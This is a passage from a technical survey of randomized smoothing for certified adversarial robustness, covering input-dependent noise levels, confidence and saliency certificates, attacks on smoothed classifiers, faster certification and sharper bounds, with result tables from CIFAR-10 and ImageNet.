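where ∇F is the gradient with respect to x at fixed σ. The first term has length at most 1, and for constant σ it is the only one. The second term has no general limit, since σ(x) may change as fast as one likes. For a half-space classifier F is a distance divided by σ, so the bracket is zero. In general the equation for the probit value under heat flow shows that the bracket equals F(1 − σ²‖∇F‖²) + σ²ΔF, which need not be zero for other classifiers.

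A one-dimensional example shows that the certificate can fail when σ varies with x. Suppose the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, p_A is 0.954 and the formula gives a radius of 0.84. If σ(x) rises to 2 by x = 0.3, p_A there is only 0.379, so the smoothed classifier returns B at a point well inside that radius. H falls by 1.46 over this distance of 0.3.

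In high dimensions, a far smaller change in σ is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, let A be a ball around x with radius 56.8σ, slightly more than the typical noise length of 55.4σ. For the same x, p_A is 0.97 under noise σ and 0.03 under noise 1.05σ. A certificate that must hold for every base classifier can therefore allow very little variation in σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* establishes restrictions of this kind.

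Eiras and colleagues address this problem by having the system store the regions it has already certified, so that later inputs cannot invalidate an earlier certificate. In the reported results, the system abstains wherever two regions overlap. On CIFAR-10 networks trained by the method of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 rose from 51% with fixed noise to 62% with a σ chosen per image and 77% with a Σ chosen per image. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the three figures were 41%, 46% and 62%.

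These figures are not directly comparable with those for an ordinary smoothed classifier, because the prediction now depends on earlier inputs. If the system has never certified the original image, it chooses a new Σ for an altered copy, and nothing guarantees that the two predictions agree.

### Certifying the noise level: Dual Randomized Smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* restores the guarantee without a memory. Suppose σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of an input. Inside that ball, the classifier is the same as an ordinary smoothed classifier with that σ, which has a certified radius R_c at the input. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance min(R_σ, R_c) of the input. Outside the ball, σ may vary in any way.

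This freedom comes from the separate certificate for σ, although the paper attributes it to using the Lipschitz proof instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Either proof would work, because σ is constant wherever the theorem applies the proof.

The method obtains R_σ by treating the choice of noise as a classification task whose labels are a few allowed noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10). A small network predicts the best level for an image. This network is smoothed with a fixed σ of 1.0, so the standard formula certifies its prediction. A second smoothed classifier then uses the chosen level to label the image. Each stage is allowed half of the total error probability, which reduces the radius only slightly. If 99% of 100,000 samples fall in the leading class, the radius at σ = 1 drops from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

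For training, the researchers compute the certified radius of each training image at every allowed level and train the first network to select the level with the largest radius. They also penalize it for choosing different levels on different noisy copies of an image, because an unstable choice makes R_σ small. They can then fine-tune the second classifier on the chosen levels. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

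The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with 10,000 samples per certificate. All the methods use a diffusion model to remove noise from the noisy image before classifying it. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several fixed noise levels and selects the largest one that certifies the input.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
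| Fixed, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Dual, not fine-tuned | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

The paper's headline improvements of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 are relative gains over Multiscale, or about six percentage points each. The results against fixed noise are mixed. The fine-tuned dual classifier beats fixed noise of σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table but loses to σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.25, even though the fixed-noise classifiers were not fine-tuned. On ImageNet, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 gives 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, while the dual classifier gives 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6%. At radius 2.0, the dual classifier gives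 17.0%, compared with zero for σ = 0.5 and 24.0% for σ = 1.0.

The method provides one classifier with useful certificates at both small and large radii, but it is still far from what such a classifier could achieve. If the first network always picked the noise level with the largest radius for the correct class, and R_σ never limited the certified radius, certified accuracy would at least equal the best fixed-noise figure at every radius. With the same classifier and no fine-tuning, it falls 16 percentage points short of that figure at radius 0.5. Mistakes in choosing σ and small values of R_σ must account for the gap.

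### Average scores and saliency maps

Nothing in the Lipschitz bound requires the base function to output labels. If it gives a score between 0 and 1, and e(x) is the average score under Gaussian noise, then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e(x)) − ‖v‖/σ) ≤ e(x + v) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e(x)) + ‖v‖/σ).

If scores lie between a and b, subtracting a and dividing by b − a rescales them to [0, 1]. With σ = 0.5, for example, an average rescaled score of 0.8 cannot fall below 0.67 under a perturbation of length 0.2.

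Levine, Singla and Feizi used this in 2019 for saliency maps. Each pixel's importance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, takes the place of a class score. If pixels i and j have average scores eᵢ > eⱼ, pixel i keeps the higher score under every perturbation shorter than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(eⱼ)).

The same calculation gives a guarantee for a list of the K most important pixels. Comparing a listed pixel i with the pixel ranked K + 1 gives a radius within which no pixel from outside the list can overtake i. At most K − 1 pixels can then rank above i, so it stays on the list. The number of listed pixels whose radius exceeds a given perturbation length is a guaranteed minimum overlap between the old list and the new one.

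### Confidence scores and their distribution

An ordinary smoothed classifier counts a vote with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* points out that an image can therefore have a large certified radius even if the network is unsure on every noisy copy. The paper instead certifies a radius within which the average confidence stays above a chosen threshold.

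The bound on e(x + v) above already gives such a radius, but it allows for the worst distribution of scores with the given average, in which every score is 0 or 1. One can do better by recording the whole distribution. For each level s, let P_s(x) be the probability that the score is at least s. Whether the score reaches s is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing inequality applies to P_s. For scores between 0 and 1, the average is the integral of P_s over s, and therefore

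e(x + v) ≥ ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_s(x)) − ‖v‖/σ) ds, from 0 to 1.

In practice the paper uses a finite set of levels, which turns the integral into a sum. This bound is also tight. The worst-case base function decreases in steps along the direction of the perturbation, with one half-space for each level.

Suppose the network gives a score of exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average alone guarantees a score above one half only within 0.13σ. The exact distribution shows that the score never changes, so the radius is infinite. Sampling gives a radius between these two. The paper uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in all the P_s at once. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance that the bound fails, the error is at most 0.006 and the certified radius is 1.17σ.

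Using the distribution of scores also gives a tighter limit than the inequality in the heat-equation section that subtracts a term for scores strictly between 0 and 1. When every score is 0.1 or 0.9 and the average is 0.5, that inequality limits the gradient to 0.358/σ. In the same example, P_s is one half for s between 0.1 and 0.9 and constant elsewhere, so using the distribution lowers the limit to 0.8 × 0.399/σ = 0.319/σ.

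To certify the predicted class as well, the paper applies the method to the margin, which is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. If the average margin is positive, the predicted class has the highest average score.

### Forecasts

A probabilistic forecaster takes a series of past values and returns a probability distribution for each future value. Yoon and colleagues call the forecaster ε–η robust if every input change smaller than η moves each of these distributions by less than ε in Wasserstein distance, which for a single future value is the average distance between matching quantiles of the two distributions. They extend the definition to observations that arrive after the first forecast. The size of the change is then the gap between these observations and the model's predictions for them, and the old and new forecasts should agree on the dates they share.

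For changes to the past values themselves, the smoothing inequality limits the movement directly. Add Gaussian noise to the past series many times and average the resulting forecast distributions. For any value y, the probability that the forecast assigns to outcomes of at most y is a score between 0 and 1, so its smoothed version obeys the bound on average scores. Applying the bound at every y shows that, after a perturbation v, the new q-quantile lies between the old quantiles at levels

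Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖v‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖v‖/σ).

If the original smoothed forecast is Gaussian with standard deviation s, changing the input by v moves each quantile by at most s‖v‖/σ, and the same bound holds for the Wasserstein distance between the old and new forecasts. For example, if a sales forecast has a standard deviation of 20 units and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, changes to the past sales figures with an L2 norm of 5 units can shift the forecast by at most 10 units. A wider forecast has a weaker guarantee in units of sales, because the inequality limits changes in probability, and the same change in probability can move the quantiles of a wider distribution further.

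## Experiments on trained networks: certified accuracy against accuracy under attack

No formula describes the class regions of a trained network, so nobody can compute its true radius the way they can for a half-space or a ball. Experiments can only bound the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within a radius r. Certified accuracy at r is a lower bound, because some robust images are not certified. Accuracy under attack is the share of images still classified correctly under the worst perturbation an attack has found within r. It is an upper bound, because attacks fail on some fragile images.

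### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen and colleagues classify 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the leading class A, then classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A. Using the same copies for both steps would bias the count upwards, since a class can lead by luck. The Clopper-Pearson method converts the count into a lower confidence limit for p_A, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would have probability 0.001. If the limit is above one half, the certified radius is σ times the probit of the limit; otherwise, the procedure abstains.

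The ceiling of about 3.8σ on sampled radii, which appeared in the earlier examples, comes from the case where all the votes go to A. The probability of n votes for A out of n is p_A^n, and setting this equal to 0.001 for n = 100,000 gives

p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.81.

More samples raise this ceiling on the certified radius slowly, from 3.20σ with 10,000 samples to 4.35σ with a million. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 samples, but the formula gives 218,000, and 5σ would need 24 million. With 100,000 samples, accepting a 1% chance of error instead of 0.1% only raises the ceiling to 3.91σ.

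Below the ceiling, sampling costs much less.

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Radius if the vote share were exact | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 1.28σ | 1.26σ |
| 99,000 | 2.33σ | 2.29σ |
| 99,900 | 3.09σ | 3.00σ |
| 99,990 | 3.72σ | 3.49σ |
| 100,000 | infinite | 3.81σ |

The ceiling explains why certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in published results. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.91, certified accuracy is 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at 2.0. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues contains a misprint. It lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the ceiling for 100,000 votes, and their full results give this figure for σ = 1.0.

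A few certificates may be false, since each has up to a 0.1% chance of error. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, which would lower their 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to about 48%. The small test set matters more, because using only 500 images gives the 49% a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier

An attack on a smoothed classifier has to lower the correct class's average score over the noise. Salman and colleagues average the network's class probabilities over m noisy copies of the current image and use the negative logarithm of the correct class's average as the loss. They repeatedly step along the gradient to increase this loss. If a step takes the image farther than r from the original, they move it back to within that distance.

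The attack has to average the probabilities over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses of the individual copies, and found such attacks ineffective. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every noisy copy, while a second gives it 0.999 on 60% of the copies and 0.0001 on the rest. The average loss is 0.80 for the first perturbation and 3.68 for the second, so the older attack picks the second, although the network still classifies 60% of the copies correctly. The loss of the average probability is 0.80 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the newer attack picks the first, which makes the network misclassify every copy.

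Salman and colleagues tested their attack on the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues, with σ between 0.12 and 1.0. They ran the attack for 20 steps and used the best network at each radius. With one noise sample per step, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. With more samples it became stronger, and accuracy under attack moved closer to certified accuracy. Using more than 128 samples brought no noticeable improvement. They plot the gap between the two accuracies but do not tabulate it.

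### Why the two accuracies differ

Certified accuracy can be lower than accuracy under attack because the attack misses some adversarial perturbations, because sampling lowers the certified radius, or because the network's class regions differ from the worst-case half-space.

Weak attacks account for some of the gap, since using more noise samples narrowed it. The plateau at 128 samples suggests that noisy gradients are no longer the main problem, but the attack could still fail because gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. The attack also targets the network's average probabilities, whereas the smoothed classifier counts votes.

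Sampling error is easier to rule out because its size is known. At σ = 0.25, it reduces the certified radius of an image with 99% of the votes by only 0.009. The loss is large only near the maximum certifiable radius, and choosing the best network at each radius partly avoids it by switching to a network with a larger σ.

Using 1 − p_A as the upper bound on p_B also lowers certified accuracy, because the procedure then abstains whenever the leading class has less than half the votes, even if it is far ahead of every other class. At radii of 1.0 and above, the procedure abstained on 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images with the best networks of Cohen and colleagues. Computing confidence limits for several classes at once can recover some of these images.

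Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error, so an attack can succeed merely by bringing the vote close to a tie. They found that measured accuracy under attack rises when the classifier uses more votes. With few votes, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack therefore looks smaller than it is.

The experiments are least informative about the shape of the class regions, because only a successful attack is conclusive. If an attack changes the prediction just beyond the certified radius, the certificate is nearly exact for that image. When an attack fails at twice the radius, the boundary may be farther away, or the attack may have missed a closer part of it. The ball in many dimensions had a true radius several times its certified radius, and we cannot determine from the measured gap how many real images are like that.

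### Training on attacks

Salman and colleagues also used their attack to train better base classifiers. For each training image, they look for a perturbation that makes the current smoothed classifier misclassify it, then train the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. They certify the trained classifier with the same procedure as Cohen and colleagues, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the attack worked during training. Certified accuracy rises only if the network classifies more noisy copies correctly.

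The table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, of the best network at each radius on CIFAR-10. The networks in the last column also used pre-training on ImageNet and 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Radius | Trained on noise | Trained on attacks and noise | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 29 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

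The gain at radius 2.25 is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists 8% instead of 4% for the network trained on noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the new networks was higher than the accuracy under attack of the old ones. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the new networks are more robust, however loose the bounds are.

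Training against larger perturbations shifts robustness towards larger radii. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks with σ = 0.5, raising the maximum length of the training perturbations from 0.25 to 2.0 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 10% to 23%, but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 64% to 47%. Attacking the base classifier instead of the smoothed one during training gave lower certified accuracy at all radii.

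These results date from 2019, and later work has improved on them more clearly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, the denoised classifiers with fixed noise described in the previous section reached 64.4% on ImageNet and 57.0% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is about the same as that of adversarial training without extra data, although it used only 10,000 votes per image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares several later methods at σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, an ensemble of noise-trained networks has a certified accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on ImageNet, compared with 41.4% and 45.4% for a single network. The paper lists UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise, at 78.4% and 58.9%. The UCAN figures may not be comparable with the others, because asymmetric noise certifies a region that is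 not a ball, and a single number for its size need not be an L2 radius.

### Reducing the cost of sampling

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 votes, it took 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. Certification is impractically slow on small devices. Lin and colleagues report 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a compact network on a Raspberry Pi 4.

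Better statistical methods can make certification faster without changing the guarantee. A 2024 method by Voracek uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however long sampling continues, so it can stop sampling as soon as the result is clear. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this method takes 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. A test on one noisy copy of an image decides whether to approve the image, for example by checking whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using calibration images. This limits the share of all inputs that the test approves even though an attacker has changed the prediction.

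One version of the method uses the smoothing inequality directly, because the rate of false approvals under noise is an average score. To keep this rate below 5% under perturbations of length 0.14 with σ = 0.5, the calibration has to keep it below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%

on unperturbed images. In an ImageNet experiment with these settings, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 samples certified 70.1% of images. The cheap test approved 56.1% and ran the network once, plus 50 times to choose the label. But the 5% limit is an average over inputs and guarantees nothing about a particular image. If 5% of all inputs were false approvals, they would make up about 9% of the approved images.

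### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. The method needs one run of the network per image, plus the network's derivatives.

1. It replaces all layers except the last with a linear approximation at x, and treats the weights of the last layer as Gaussian to reflect uncertainty left after training. The raw class scores under noise then have an approximately Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance.
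2. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities.
3. The method draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often class A has the highest probability. It then calculates a confidence limit and a radius from the count as usual.

Drawing the lists is fast because it does not involve the network. The table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, that Lin and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.5.

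| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, network trained without noise | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary smoothing, network trained with noise | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, network trained without noise | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

On ImageNet, the method reaches 46.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 in 10.8 seconds, compared with 34.6% in 123.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing of a noise-trained network. On the Raspberry Pi 4, it reduces the time from 691 seconds to 1.4.

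Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee of smoothing. The confidence limit covers only the error from drawing finitely many lists, but the guarantee also requires it to cover the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's actual votes. They prove that the Gaussian and Dirichlet distributions are close when the covariance of the class scores is small, but this result contains a constant that they do not calculate, leaves out the error of the linear approximation, and is not used to calculate the radius. The linear approximation assumes short noise vectors, whereas at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 28.

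When the covariance is large, the Laplace bridge can greatly overestimate p_A. Take ten classes, with a mean score of 9 for A and −1 for each of the others, and suppose that the noise gives every score an independent standard deviation of 10. Class A then has the highest score only 34% of the time, so ordinary smoothing would abstain. Under the Dirichlet distribution from the paper's formula, A fails to come first about once in 100 million draws. All 100,000 draws would almost certainly go to A, and the method would certify its maximum radius of 3.79σ. (The maximum is slightly below 3.81σ because the method uses half the failure probability in its confidence limit.)

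The reported results suggest that such overestimates are common. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be at least Φ(2) = 0.977. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing claims this for the correct class on 75.2% of the CIFAR-10 images. When Lin and colleagues count actual votes for a network trained without noise, the correct class gets a certified majority on only 8.4% of images. If both figures come from the same network, as the description implies, the claimed bound on p_A is false for about two thirds of the images. Training on noise somewhat lowers the certified accuracy of their method but greatly increases that of ordinary smoothing.

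Applying the certificate to the Dirichlet probability instead of the actual votes would not make it valid. The 1/σ bound holds for the average of one fixed base function over the noise. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing makes a new linear approximation at every input, so its probabilities at x and x′ come from different functions, and nothing limits how fast they change from one to the other. Lin and colleagues evaluate certified accuracy and speed but do not attack the certified images. An attack could refute the certificates by changing predictions inside the certified radius on more than the permitted 0.1% of images.

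## Sharper bounds from more information about the classifier

Two parallel half-spaces attain the radius R, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A larger radius requires another fact about the base classifier that rules out these half-spaces. Researchers have used the gradient of the smoothed probability, the votes under a second kind of noise, and the smoothness of the base classifier itself. The extra information that is easiest to get is already in the vote count. The usual procedure replaces p_B with 1 − p_A and ignores how the votes divide among the other classes.

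### Confidence limits for several classes

Estimating p_B separately requires upper limits that hold for all rival classes at once, because nobody knows in advance which one is the true runner-up. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error α equally among the c classes, so the chance that any limit fails is at most α, however the votes depend on one another. On ImageNet, with α = 0.001 and a thousand classes, each limit may fail with probability at most one in a million, which makes all of them looser. Some earlier papers instead gave α/2 to each of the two leading classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* includes a counterexample in which this shortcut fails with probability greater than α.

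The same paper proposes a cheaper valid division, called class partitioning.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies. Keep the leading class and the runner-up separate, and merge all other classes into one group.
2. While the group has more votes than the runner-up, take its largest class out and treat that class separately.
3. Classify fresh noisy copies. Compute a lower limit for the leader and an upper limit for each separate rival and for the group, dividing α equally among these limits.

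No class in the group can be more probable than the whole group, so one upper limit on the group's probability applies to every class in it. The procedure typically needs only three to five limits.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, 7,000 are classified as A, 1,000 as B and the rest as many other classes. Bounding p_B by 1 − p_A gives a radius of 0.48σ. The Bonferroni correction over a thousand classes gives 0.83σ, and class partitioning with five limits gives 0.85σ. Most of the gain here comes from estimating p_B instead of bounding it by 1 − p_A. If nearly all the remaining copies were classified as a single rival class, 1 − p_A would give the largest radius, because it uses the whole error budget on a single limit.

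Experiments on noise-trained networks show the same pattern. With a lot of noise, the votes spread over many classes and the Bonferroni limits certify more images than 1 − p_A does, but they certify fewer when there is little noise. Class partitioning certifies about as many images as the better of these two methods and sometimes more, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### The gradient at the input

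The optimisation proof shows that the smoothed classifier's gradient at x has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. If the gradient is shorter than this, the base classifier cannot be a half-space. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* finds the new worst case among all base classifiers with the same p and the same gradient length at x.

Let z be the component of the noise in the direction of the perturbation, in units of σ. Moving the input by sσ multiplies the weight of each noise vector by exp(sz − s²/2). p fixes the average of the base score f, and the gradient fixes the average of z·f. Under these two constraints, the worst f is 1 where the exponential lies below some straight line λ₁ + λ₂z and 0 elsewhere. An exponential can lie below a straight line only on a single interval, so the region where the worst f is 1 is a slab.

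If the near face of the slab is bσ from x and the far face is aσ away on the other side, then

Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇p(x)‖.

These equations determine a and b, and the certificate is

p(x + v) ≥ Φ(b − ‖v‖/σ) − Φ(−a − ‖v‖/σ).

The certified radius is the distance at which the right-hand side falls to one half. When the gradient has its maximum length, a is infinite, the slab becomes a half-space and the radius equals the ordinary one. When the gradient is zero, x lies at the centre of the slab, and the certificate is exact for the slabs in the section on computable classifiers. For a slab of half-width 2σ, the certified radius rises from 1.69σ to 2.00σ.

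| p_A | Ordinary radius | Gradient at half its maximum | Gradient zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

Even a zero gradient adds less than half a σ to the certified radius. It shows only that the errors around x balance, which can happen with just two error regions on opposite sides. A ball-shaped class region has errors in every direction, but the gradient cannot show this. For the ball of radius 56.4σ in 3,072 dimensions, with the input at its centre, the certificate rises from 1.42σ to 1.76σ, while the true radius is 10.6σ. The second-order certificate is the largest that p and the gradient length allow, so a larger one would require further measurements.

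Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same L2 certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They also used the direction of the gradient, which makes the certified region larger in some directions than in others. In the extreme case where the gradient has its maximum length, the base classifier must be a half-space facing along the gradient, and every input on the original input's side of the smoothed boundary gets the same prediction. The L2 radius doesn't grow, because the nearest boundary point is as close as before. But if the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, the L1 radius grows by a factor of √3072, or about 55. The paper likewise reports significant improvements for L1 perturbations and for L2 perturbations confined to one colour channel, but smaller ones for general L2 perturbations.

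The theory also covers higher derivatives. A smoothed probability equals its Taylor series everywhere, so its derivatives at one input together determine its value at every other input. Measuring enough of them would in principle certify the exact region where p_A stays above one half, but measuring even the first derivative takes a lot of computation.

### The cost of measuring the gradient

A longer gradient means a smaller certificate, so the procedure needs an upper confidence limit on the gradient's length. (*Tight Second-Order Certificates* calls this a lower bound at one point, but its theorem has the right direction.) Estimating each coordinate separately would add up thousands of small errors. The paper instead takes pairs of independent noise vectors δ and δ′ and averages

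f(x + δ)·f(x + δ′)·(δ·δ′).

By Stein's formula, the expected value is σ⁴‖∇p(x)‖². With n pairs in d dimensions and failure probability η, the paper's error bound for σ²‖∇p‖² is 4√(d·ln(1/η)/n).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 50,000 and η = 0.0005, this error is 2.7, whereas σ²‖∇p‖² cannot exceed 0.16. Reducing the error to 0.16 takes about 30 million noisy copies. The estimate also uses up part of the error budget, so with too few samples the new certificate is smaller than the ordinary one. Experiments on handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels showed no significant gains below 10 million samples per image. The number of samples needed by Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator grows with √d instead of d.

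Dipole smoothing, which *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* also introduces, avoids the dependence on dimension. It classifies x + δ and x − δ together and estimates two probabilities: S, that both copies belong to class A, and N, that x + δ does and x − δ does not. If both copies are errors, they cannot lie in the same direction from x. The resulting certificate is

p(x + v) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(N) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − S)/2) − r),

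with r = ‖v‖/σ. If p_A = 0.9 and errors always come in opposite pairs, the radius is 1.64σ, as for a zero gradient. If errors at opposite points are independent, it is only 1.31σ, barely above the ordinary 1.28σ. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured gains were modest and clearest with a million samples. They went mainly to images with small radii. Large radii sometimes shrank because of the extra estimation error, typically by less than 1%.

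### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original smoothed classifier but also measures how often the base classifier returns A under a second noise distribution, mainly the original noise restricted to vectors shorter than a chosen length. If the base classifier makes almost no errors on these shorter vectors, most of its errors must lie far from x.

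In the ball example, if the second noise is the Gaussian cut off at 56.4σ, the radius of the ball, every noisy copy falls in class A. Together with p_A = 0.922, this identifies the class region completely, so the certificate equals the true radius of 10.6σ. The paper's first theorem extends this result to any two-class problem in which the second noise covers exactly one class region.

Finite sampling again removes much of the gain. With 100,000 copies, we can only show that the probability of error under the second noise is below about 0.00007. This bound still allows a flat-sided error region 3.8σ away, so the sampled radius for the ball must stay below 3.8σ.

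A second theorem does not require knowing the class region. If the base classifier makes no errors within a ball around x that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, the method certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d in sufficiently high dimensions, using a modified Gaussian whose samples vary more in length. The formula gives 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 7.8σ for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, so the growth with √d starts to matter only for large images. In experiments with 100,000 samples, Li and colleagues obtained consistently larger radii than the ordinary certificate on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They describe the gains from gradient-based certificates as relatively marginal.

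### A base classifier with a known Lipschitz constant

Now suppose each class score of the base classifier is L-Lipschitz before smoothing. A half-space classifier jumps from 0 to 1, so this assumption excludes it. The new worst case is a ramp, which is 0 up to some plane, rises with slope L over a distance of 1/L, and is 1 from there on.

To prove this, fix a direction u and average the score over all noise components perpendicular to u. The result is a function q(z) of the noise component z along u, and q still lies between 0 and 1 and is still L-Lipschitz. Let h be the ramp with the same average as q under the noise.

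1. Before the ramp begins, h is 0, so q − h cannot be negative.
2. On the ramp, q rises no faster than h, so q − h cannot increase.
3. After the ramp ends, h is 1, so q − h cannot be positive.

The difference q − h therefore changes sign at most once, at some point c, and (z − c)(q(z) − h(z)) ≤ 0 everywhere. Since q and h have the same average, averaging over the noise gives E[z·q(z)] ≤ E[z·h(z)]. By Stein's formula, the ramp has the largest smoothed slope.

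The slope of a smoothed ramp is L times the probability that a noisy copy lands on the ramp. This probability is highest when the ramp is centred on x, so the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed probability is at most

L(2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

As σ goes to 0, all the copies land on the ramp and the bound tends to L. As L grows, the ramp turns into a jump and the bound tends to 1/(σ√(2π)), the sharp constant for an arbitrary base classifier. For L = 1 the bounds compare as follows.

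| σ | From the network alone | From smoothing alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.989 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.596 | 0.954 |
| 0.399 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.790 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.383 |

Combining the two facts helps most when each alone gives the same Lipschitz constant, which happens at σ = 1/(L√(2π)). The combined constant is then 21% lower, so the certified radius is 27% larger for the same probabilities.

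Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, prove the same formula, written with the error function. They pair each noise vector with its mirror image instead of comparing with a ramp. They attribute the factor of 2 improvement over the constant of Salman and colleagues to the assumption that the base classifier is Lipschitz. But the sharp constant holds without that assumption. In the example, the assumption accounts only for the further reduction from 0.798 to 0.683.

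Their second bound limits the change in the whole vector of class scores, and they test it on CIFAR-10. The base network is 5-Lipschitz by construction. Its scores sum to 3 instead of 1, which stretches the ramp, and they choose σ so that the network and the smoothing give equal bounds. All three methods in the table divide the lead of the top class by √2 times a Lipschitz constant. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with 10,000 samples for the smoothed classifiers.

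| Radius | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 40.0 | 33.6 | 27.2 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Smoothing alone | 47.9 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Both | 52.6 | 46.2 | 39.1 | 35.1 | 21.9 | 13.5 |

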